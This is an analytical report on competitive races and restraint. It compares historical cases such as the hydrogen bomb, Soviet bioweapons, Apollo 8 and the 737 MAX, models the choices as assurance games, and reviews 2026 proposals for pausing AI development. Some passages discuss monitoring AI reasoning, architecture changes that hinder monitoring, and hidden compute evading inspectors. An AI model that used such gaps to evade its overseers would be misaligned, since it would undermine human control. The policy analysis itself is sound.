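Even in the worst case, the Soviet Union would have tested a hydrogen bomb first by about five months. York thought this would hardly have mattered, because a country needs years to go from a first test to a large arsenal, and the United States already had an atomic bomb with the force of 500,000 tons of TNT. He thought the chance that restraint would have prevented the hydrogen bomb was much less than 50%, but that the benefit would have been worth a small risk.

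The outcome York thought most likely depends on the Soviets learning from American tests. He suspected that they had found clues in the fallout from the 1952 test. Holloway reports that they were not sure this test was thermonuclear, but that American tests in 1954 did spur them on. Those tests would not have happened either if the United States had held back, so York's broader argument still holds. But York had the benefit of hindsight. The commission had told Truman that the Soviet Union could probably develop the bomb about as quickly as the United States, so Truman could not have known that he had years to spare.

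### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote that the Soviet military had opposed giving up these weapons but agreed to sign because nobody would be able to tell whether the country complied.

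The Soviet programme then grew. Leading biologists told the government that genetic engineering could produce new weapons and that the country was falling behind in the field. Around 1973 the government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases. At its peak, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Few of those who knew its full purpose could safely object, and nobody else knew enough to argue for restraint.

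Soviet leaders knew they were breaking the treaty, but many officials assumed the United States was breaking it too. The United States had kept its promise, apart from the small stock that the CIA held back, but it could not prove this. An honest country therefore has its own reason to want inspections, because without them its restraint may not persuade a suspicious rival to hold back.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger, at first found this explanation plausible but later led the research that traced the deaths to the laboratory. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme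 in 1992.

The Soviet Union broke its promise for about 17 years before the defection exposed the deception. This did little damage to American security, because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A country that secretly broke a promise to slow its AI development might gain much more, especially if a small advantage could grow through recursive self-improvement.

### Apollo 8

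In August 1968 George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme at NASA, proposed sending three astronauts around the Moon on the next Saturn V rocket. NASA had planned to test the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, in Earth orbit, but the module was late. Low's plan would keep the programme moving towards President Kennedy's goal of a landing by the end of the decade.

American intelligence agencies had also warned in April 1968 that the Soviet Union might send cosmonauts around the Moon, possibly in the second half of that year but more likely in 1969. In September an unmanned Soviet spacecraft, Zond 5, carried tortoises around the Moon and returned them alive. NASA's managers have given different accounts of how much the Soviet threat mattered. The delay to the lunar module is enough to explain why Low suggested a new mission, and the Soviet threat helps explain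 why his superiors did not wait a few months for the module.

They knew the flight would be dangerous. The Saturn V had never carried people, and on its latest test, in April, two engines had shut down early and another had failed to restart. Without a lunar module, the astronauts would have no backup if their spacecraft's main engine failed in orbit around the Moon. A fire had killed three Apollo astronauts on the ground less than two years earlier, and NASA's administrator, James Webb, was shocked when he heard the plan. But engineers found the causes of the rocket's faults, and Apollo 7 tested the spacecraft successfully in October. Webb had left by then, and his successor, Thomas Paine, approved the flight in November.

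NASA's managers did not agree on a figure for the risk. The programme's design goal was a 99.9% chance that the crew would survive. Susan Borman, the commander's wife, recalled that Chris Kraft, the head of flight operations, suggested fifty-fifty when she asked about her husband's chances. William Anders, one of the crew, thought there was about a one-in-three chance they would not come back. Kraft's and Anders's estimates were private impressions rather than calculations, but they show how far an official safety target can differ from what the people involved believe.

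Apollo 8 orbited the Moon on Christmas Eve and returned safely. The Soviet Union was less of a threat than NASA had feared. Its next lunar spacecraft had lost cabin pressure and crashed in November, and no cosmonaut ever flew around the Moon. NASA would have had to take many of the same risks before a landing anyway, so fear of the Soviet Union mainly led NASA to take them sooner and without a backup engine.

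### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing was still considering whether to design a new aircraft when American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, told Boeing in 2011 that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing quickly decided to put new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer.

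The larger engines changed how the 737 handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In September 2020 a US House of Representatives committee concluded that competition with Airbus had put Boeing's staff under great pressure to keep to the schedule, cut costs and avoid slowing production. Boeing also wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to switch without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of about $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

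This goal gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. The committee found that in 2013 employees discussed the risk that describing MCAS as a new function would lead to more scrutiny and training. Boeing later persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to let it leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals, without telling the officials responsible for training that the company had made the system more powerful. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

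Some employees argued for caution. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, asked his superiors to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. They refused. Investigators have not shown that factory mistakes caused either of the later crashes, but the refusal is good evidence of how managers treated a request to slow down.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly triggered the plane's MCAS flight-control software, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. The FAA and Boeing let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the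 aircraft worldwide, in the United States for 20 months, and Boeing lost more than $20 billion.

Pressure from Airbus helps explain why Boeing chose a quick redesign and sold it on the promise of little new training, but competition was not the only cause of the crashes. Indonesian investigators also blamed the maintenance and handling of the Lion Air plane, and a committee appointed by the US Transportation Secretary found that the FAA had followed its procedures. A second sensor would have cost Boeing far less than the crashes did. Its managers accepted a danger they had badly underestimated, and passengers and crews bore most of it.

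### Comparing the cases

Leaders held back in the first five cases in this table and went ahead in the last five.

| Case | Size of lead | What was at stake | What leaders gave up or risked | Did rivals reciprocate? | What decided the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons, 1969 | Large in nuclear weapons | A weapon of doubtful value | The whole offensive programme | No | Nuclear weapons were a substitute |
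| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961 | American warheads were better | Better warheads | Nearly three years of tests | Yes, until 1961 | Public fear of fallout, and hope of preserving a lead |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Large | Control of Soviet warheads | Weapons with little remaining use | Yes, within eight days | Fear of Soviet collapse |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Small | Scientific credit | Seven months of some experiments | Yes | The scientists feared the danger themselves |
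| CFCs, 1986–1988 | DuPont led in substitutes | About 2% of DuPont's sales | An established product | Yes, under a treaty | Evidence of harm, and a market for substitutes |
| Manhattan Project, 1944–1945 | Years | Victory over Japan and power after the war | A nuclear arms race | Germany had already given up | The war with Japan, and momentum |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | A far larger nuclear arsenal | Avoiding a Soviet monopoly | A chance to avoid the weapon | Truman did not ask | Belief that the Soviets could build it |
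| Soviet biological weapons, after 1972 | Soviet leaders feared they were behind | New weapons from genetics | Accidents and exposure | The United States had already stopped | Mistrust, and no inspections |
| Apollo 8, 1968 | Perhaps a few months | National prestige | Three astronauts' lives | No | A late lunar module and fear of a Soviet flight |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2011–2019 | Boeing was behind | Sales of its most important aircraft | Passengers' and crews' lives | No | Airline orders and the cost of training |

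A long lead does not guarantee restraint. Groves and Truman had larger leads than any AI company has now, and Truman already had atomic bombs as a substitute for the hydrogen bomb. Leaders also tended to overestimate their rivals. Germany had no serious bomb project, the United States had given up its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union was further from sending people around the Moon than NASA feared. The hydrogen bomb is the main exception, because the Soviet Union was working on one.

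These are mostly famous cases, so they may not be typical. Historians study a rushed technology when it changes the world or kills people, and seldom when a company cuts a few months of testing and nothing happens. Cancelled projects are even less well known. The outcome also affects how people remember a decision. If the Apollo 8 crew had died, people might now see the flight as reckless. The table is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how often leaders hold back, but it can still disprove a general claim, such as that leaders hold back whenever they are far ahead.

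Most of the cases in which leaders went ahead also involved only two main rivals. In Polborn's model, a race is most dangerous with two competitors, because when there are more, a small cut in precautions is less likely to change who wins. In Gan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors tend to make a race more dangerous, so it is unclear whether an AI race with several leading companies would be more or less reckless than these contests.

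Few of these decisions endangered the people who made them, which is the biggest difference from AI. Boeing's executives risked their company's reputation, and NASA's managers stayed on the ground. Truman could have died in a nuclear war, but only if someone started one, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill a company's leaders without anyone intending harm. AI leaders might therefore be more careful than these leaders were, unless they believed that a rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway. The closest precedent is the fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but it is a poor test of whether leaders would stop to save themselves, because calculations soon convinced most of the physicists that this would not happen.

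## Holding back on condition that rivals do the same

President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb without asking whether the Soviet Union would hold back if the United States did. AI company leaders have been publicly asking whether their rivals would hold back. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down if every other leading developer verifiably did the same. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, that they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They gave the training pause in September as an example.

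Both companies have also slowed down alone, but only for weeks at a time. A long pause by one company might do little except change who leads. In Gan's model, a lab that almost stops on its own achieves about a quarter as much as the same limit would if it bound all three labs. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI company to pause training for six months (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

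### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

A promise to hold back together can work only if each side would keep it when the other does. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, neither would, because each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to a race. Supporters of a national AI race assume payoffs of this form, in which a state gets 4 by racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

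In an *assurance game*, each side wants to hold back if the other does, but fears being the only one to do so. The table shows one side's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore worthwhile when 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, or when *p* is at least two thirds. A leader who prefers mutual restraint but sees only a 60% chance of getting it should therefore race. A secure lead makes restraint less risky because the leader loses less by holding back alone. If that outcome were worth 1 instead of 0, a 50% chance would be enough.

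Detection also lowers the figure. Suppose each side has some chance of discovering early that the other is racing, in which case it starts racing too and both get 2. Each side then gains less by cheating and loses less if the other cheats.

| Chance of early detection | Confidence needed in the assurance game | Confidence needed in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | No level is enough |
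| 50% | 40% | 100% |
| 75% | 22% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |

Good detection can thus make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if it comes early enough for the other side to respond before the rival has won.

Penalties for racing also encourage companies to hold back. If a fine or a lost licence lowers a company's payoff from racing by one point, the confidence it needs that its rival will hold back in the assurance game falls from two thirds to one third. A penalty of more than two points makes holding back the better choice in both games, whatever the rival does, so a law with penalties that large would restrain even companies that don't trust each other.

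The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could also reduce danger in small steps. If they all trusted the same outside risk assessments, each could lower its own risk a little and wait for the others to respond, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The forecasters call this very fragile, because one defector could send everyone back to racing.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements describe an assurance game, in which each competitor prefers to hold back if the others do. But a competitor that values winning for its own sake is in a prisoner's dilemma even if its rivals aren't, because it prefers to race whatever they do. Unless something restrains that competitor, the others have good reason to race too.

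### What a conditional promise is worth

Like Anthropic's early promise to pause, a conditional promise can benefit a company that doesn't intend to keep it. In the assurance game, a company that plans to race gets 3 if its promise persuades the rival to hold back and 2 if the rival races, so a promise alone should not make rivals much more confident that the company will hold back.

A company can make its promise more believable by giving something up first. OpenAI did this on a small scale when Pachocki published its record of progress in pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. A company gives up more by letting outsiders watch and report on its training, since it will probably get caught if it later cheats. The promise also has to be specific enough that a breach would be clear. Felstead quotes Anthropic's requirement that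 a credible pause specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but Anthropic's June pledge specified none of these.

Most of the other leaders have been even vaguer. After Amodei called for pacing on 12 September 2026, Altman agreed and promised to let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, did not endorse any particular policy. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis endorsed a variation of the proposal within hours. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) also counts Hassabis as a supporter, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a dissenter. These responses make it easier to propose a common rule,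 but they show little about what limit Google or xAI would accept.

Amodei's position is also unclear. Anthropic's June pledge covered a temporary pause, but Amodei rejects a general halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. That reason would no longer apply if China paused too, but he would still have his other reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects he would not.

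### Who would check and who would punish

The main proposals differ most in who would enforce them.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | Who would punish violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Outside experts working inside each company | Nobody, unless a law requires them |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a powerful new model to build its successor | Evaluators and government | Government |
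| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Progress past an agreed level without stronger safeguards | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Futures Project's domestic rules | Computing power for capability research, or the models that may assist it | Auditors inside each company | US government |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Frontier development in the United States and China | Inspectors from both countries | Each government at home; between the two, the threat of ending the deal |

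Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, each company would give employee-like access to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents them from agreeing. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He does not insist on this order, but he puts evaluators first because companies can't otherwise verify one another's promises. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, because passing laws takes time.

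In November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making models more capable, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Government agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

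The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. At the pace of Anthropic's autumn releases, its researchers would be working with a model about five generations old. The rule would slow development most if AI was rapidly improving itself, so people who doubt that this will happen should expect to lose little by accepting the rule. But companies keep adjusting models after the main training run, so a regulator would have to decide when training ends.

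OpenAI proposes limits on capability instead. Companies would agree on a first threshold and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as a better way to monitor AI than reading its written reasoning. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI doesn't say in its November essay who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. A law could settle both, but OpenAI doesn't ask for one in the essay. In an earlier report, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

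### What embedded evaluators have been allowed to see

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. In October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models are off limits. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise speak to the evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

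Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove information in a few narrow categories. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the removed information. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological dangers, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

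METR is not allowed to see model architecture, which is a real gap in its access because a change in architecture could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. That is a serious problem for judging whether a model is safe, but checking that a company has paused pretraining should be easier, because a large run occupies many chips for weeks.

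The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A rival that has to rely on METR's findings might want evaluators without such ties, even though the ties don't show that METR has softened its findings.

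A company that gives evaluators access voluntarily can also withdraw it just when they find something that would delay its next model. Evaluators would need the legal backing that bank supervisors have before rivals could count on them.

### Measuring capability across companies

Rivals need a common measure to set a common threshold, and OpenAI favours *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. A lower score is better. OpenAI reports that the logarithm of perplexity on its own computer code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and the third model 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70,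 or a probability of roughly 50%, but does not know what they will be.

Perplexity is appealing because it has kept falling as models improved, while ordinary tests become useless once every model passes them. But Pachocki acknowledges that companies use different training and test data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Nobody outside OpenAI can check scores on its private code. An evaluator could instead test every model on the same secret text, but a model trained heavily on similar text would still look more advanced than it was.

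A limit on perplexity would also miss much of what makes models capable. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and teaching models to reason. Companies that reached a perplexity limit could keep advancing in the same way. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, but he has not set an initial limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

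Regulators could avoid part of this problem by counting chips. Under one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, a company would use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. It would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of the code. Auditors would have less need to decide what counts as safety work, because a company that labeled capability research as safety research would be giving it to its competitors.

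### Competition law and the power to order a slowdown

American companies that agree to slow down together could violate the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without hearing the justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause could count as a plain agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

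The features that make a pause credible also make it legally dangerous. If each company decides for itself to stop, there is no agreement that could be illegal, but no company can be sure the others will stop. If they commit to stopping, notify one another and punish defectors, they create evidence of an agreement. Felstead thinks companies would face less legal risk if each signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses. Even then, if one company's model failed a test, the pause would restrict other companies' products.

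A safety defence might fail. When engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. AI companies could reply that a catastrophe would harm people far beyond their customers, but they might spend years in court before learning whether judges agreed, and they could owe triple damages if they lost. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

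Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry it would strengthen the largest developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". If Congress set the limit, companies would need no exemption to obey it. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, but in June he thought it was the least likely in the near term.

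The government's power to act without a new law is less clear. The AI Futures Project believes the government could already require American companies to pace development. One of its readers replied that no existing law mentions training runs or limits on capability, that the Supreme Court has narrowed the president's emergency economic powers, and that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to increase production, not reduce it. The reader expected a new law and the rules under it to take four to six years. Another answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

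These are readers' opinions, not legal rulings, but the first reader has identified a gap. The export controls that the government used against Anthropic govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to limiting how fast a company trains models for its own use. The draft SAFE AI Act would directly give the government the power to limit that.

### Hidden chips and an agreement with China

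No court could make China or the United States keep an agreement. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, tries to design one that works even if both countries want to cheat. It assumes an unusually wise American government but a China that acts in its own interest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, describes how it would work:

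1. Both countries control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can make.
2. They use sales records and searches for large data centres to find existing chips.
3. They move the chips to data centres that each side's inspectors can monitor.
4. They let AI advance up to a shared ceiling, which they raise together, and stop in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the greatest human experts.
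5. They use these AI systems for about ten years to solve alignment before building anything more powerful.

The forecasters estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. They assume that China would use the other 1.5% for a secret military project and calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal can therefore work without perfect detection. But that timeline depends on how efficiently a hidden project could use its chips, and better algorithms would shorten it. If universities could one day train dangerous AI on their own hardware, inspectors would be unlikely to find every project.

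The agreement could also collapse for unrelated reasons. Russia, for example, suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States during the war in Ukraine. If an AI deal ended after years of restraint, both countries would have large stocks of chips ready for a sudden race. The plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to stop either country from racing ahead with those chips.

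Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might agree to hold back if its rivals do the same, partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. For the same reason, an American president who thinks the United States is far ahead would have more to give up. Monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop, and inspections also need political trust. The United States set up its agency for inspecting Soviet weapons sites only in 1988, after decades of arms negotiations.

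The United States could slow down first, without an agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, partly because it would have fewer American advances to copy. American companies could slow down for part of that year, and the government could let them speed up again if China came close. This would give China a chance to slow down too while limiting what the United States could lose, but it would depend on good intelligence about unreleased Chinese models. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips while seeking cooperation, but the restrictions could make China suspect that the United States wants to keep it behind.

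### Whether common rules protect the leaders

The American Conservative argues that Amodei's proposals would create an AI cartel, because established companies can afford evaluators and lawyers while new ones can't. Karpf also stresses that Amodei is proposing to slow a race his own company is winning. But a rule can reduce the danger and still enrich a company that supports it, as the limits on CFCs did with DuPont.

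How much an agreement to hold back would protect the leaders depends on what it limits. A cap on capability stops the leader first and lets the companies behind it catch up. A waiting period for frontier models also mainly slows companies near the front. But if every company may use the same percentage of its computing power for capability research, the one with the most chips can still do the most, and its rivals may never catch up.

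Congress could exempt companies whose models are well below the frontier and fund evaluators through a fee on the largest developers. A newcomer that built a frontier model would still have to follow the same rules as Anthropic or Google, because its AI could do as much harm as theirs.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*. A ban would protect the leading companies' position less than a limit on the pace of development would, because their rivals could catch up to the point where the ban applied. It would also take away the prize the leaders are racing for, so a company's response to such a bill would be better evidence of its willingness to stop than its support for pacing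 is.
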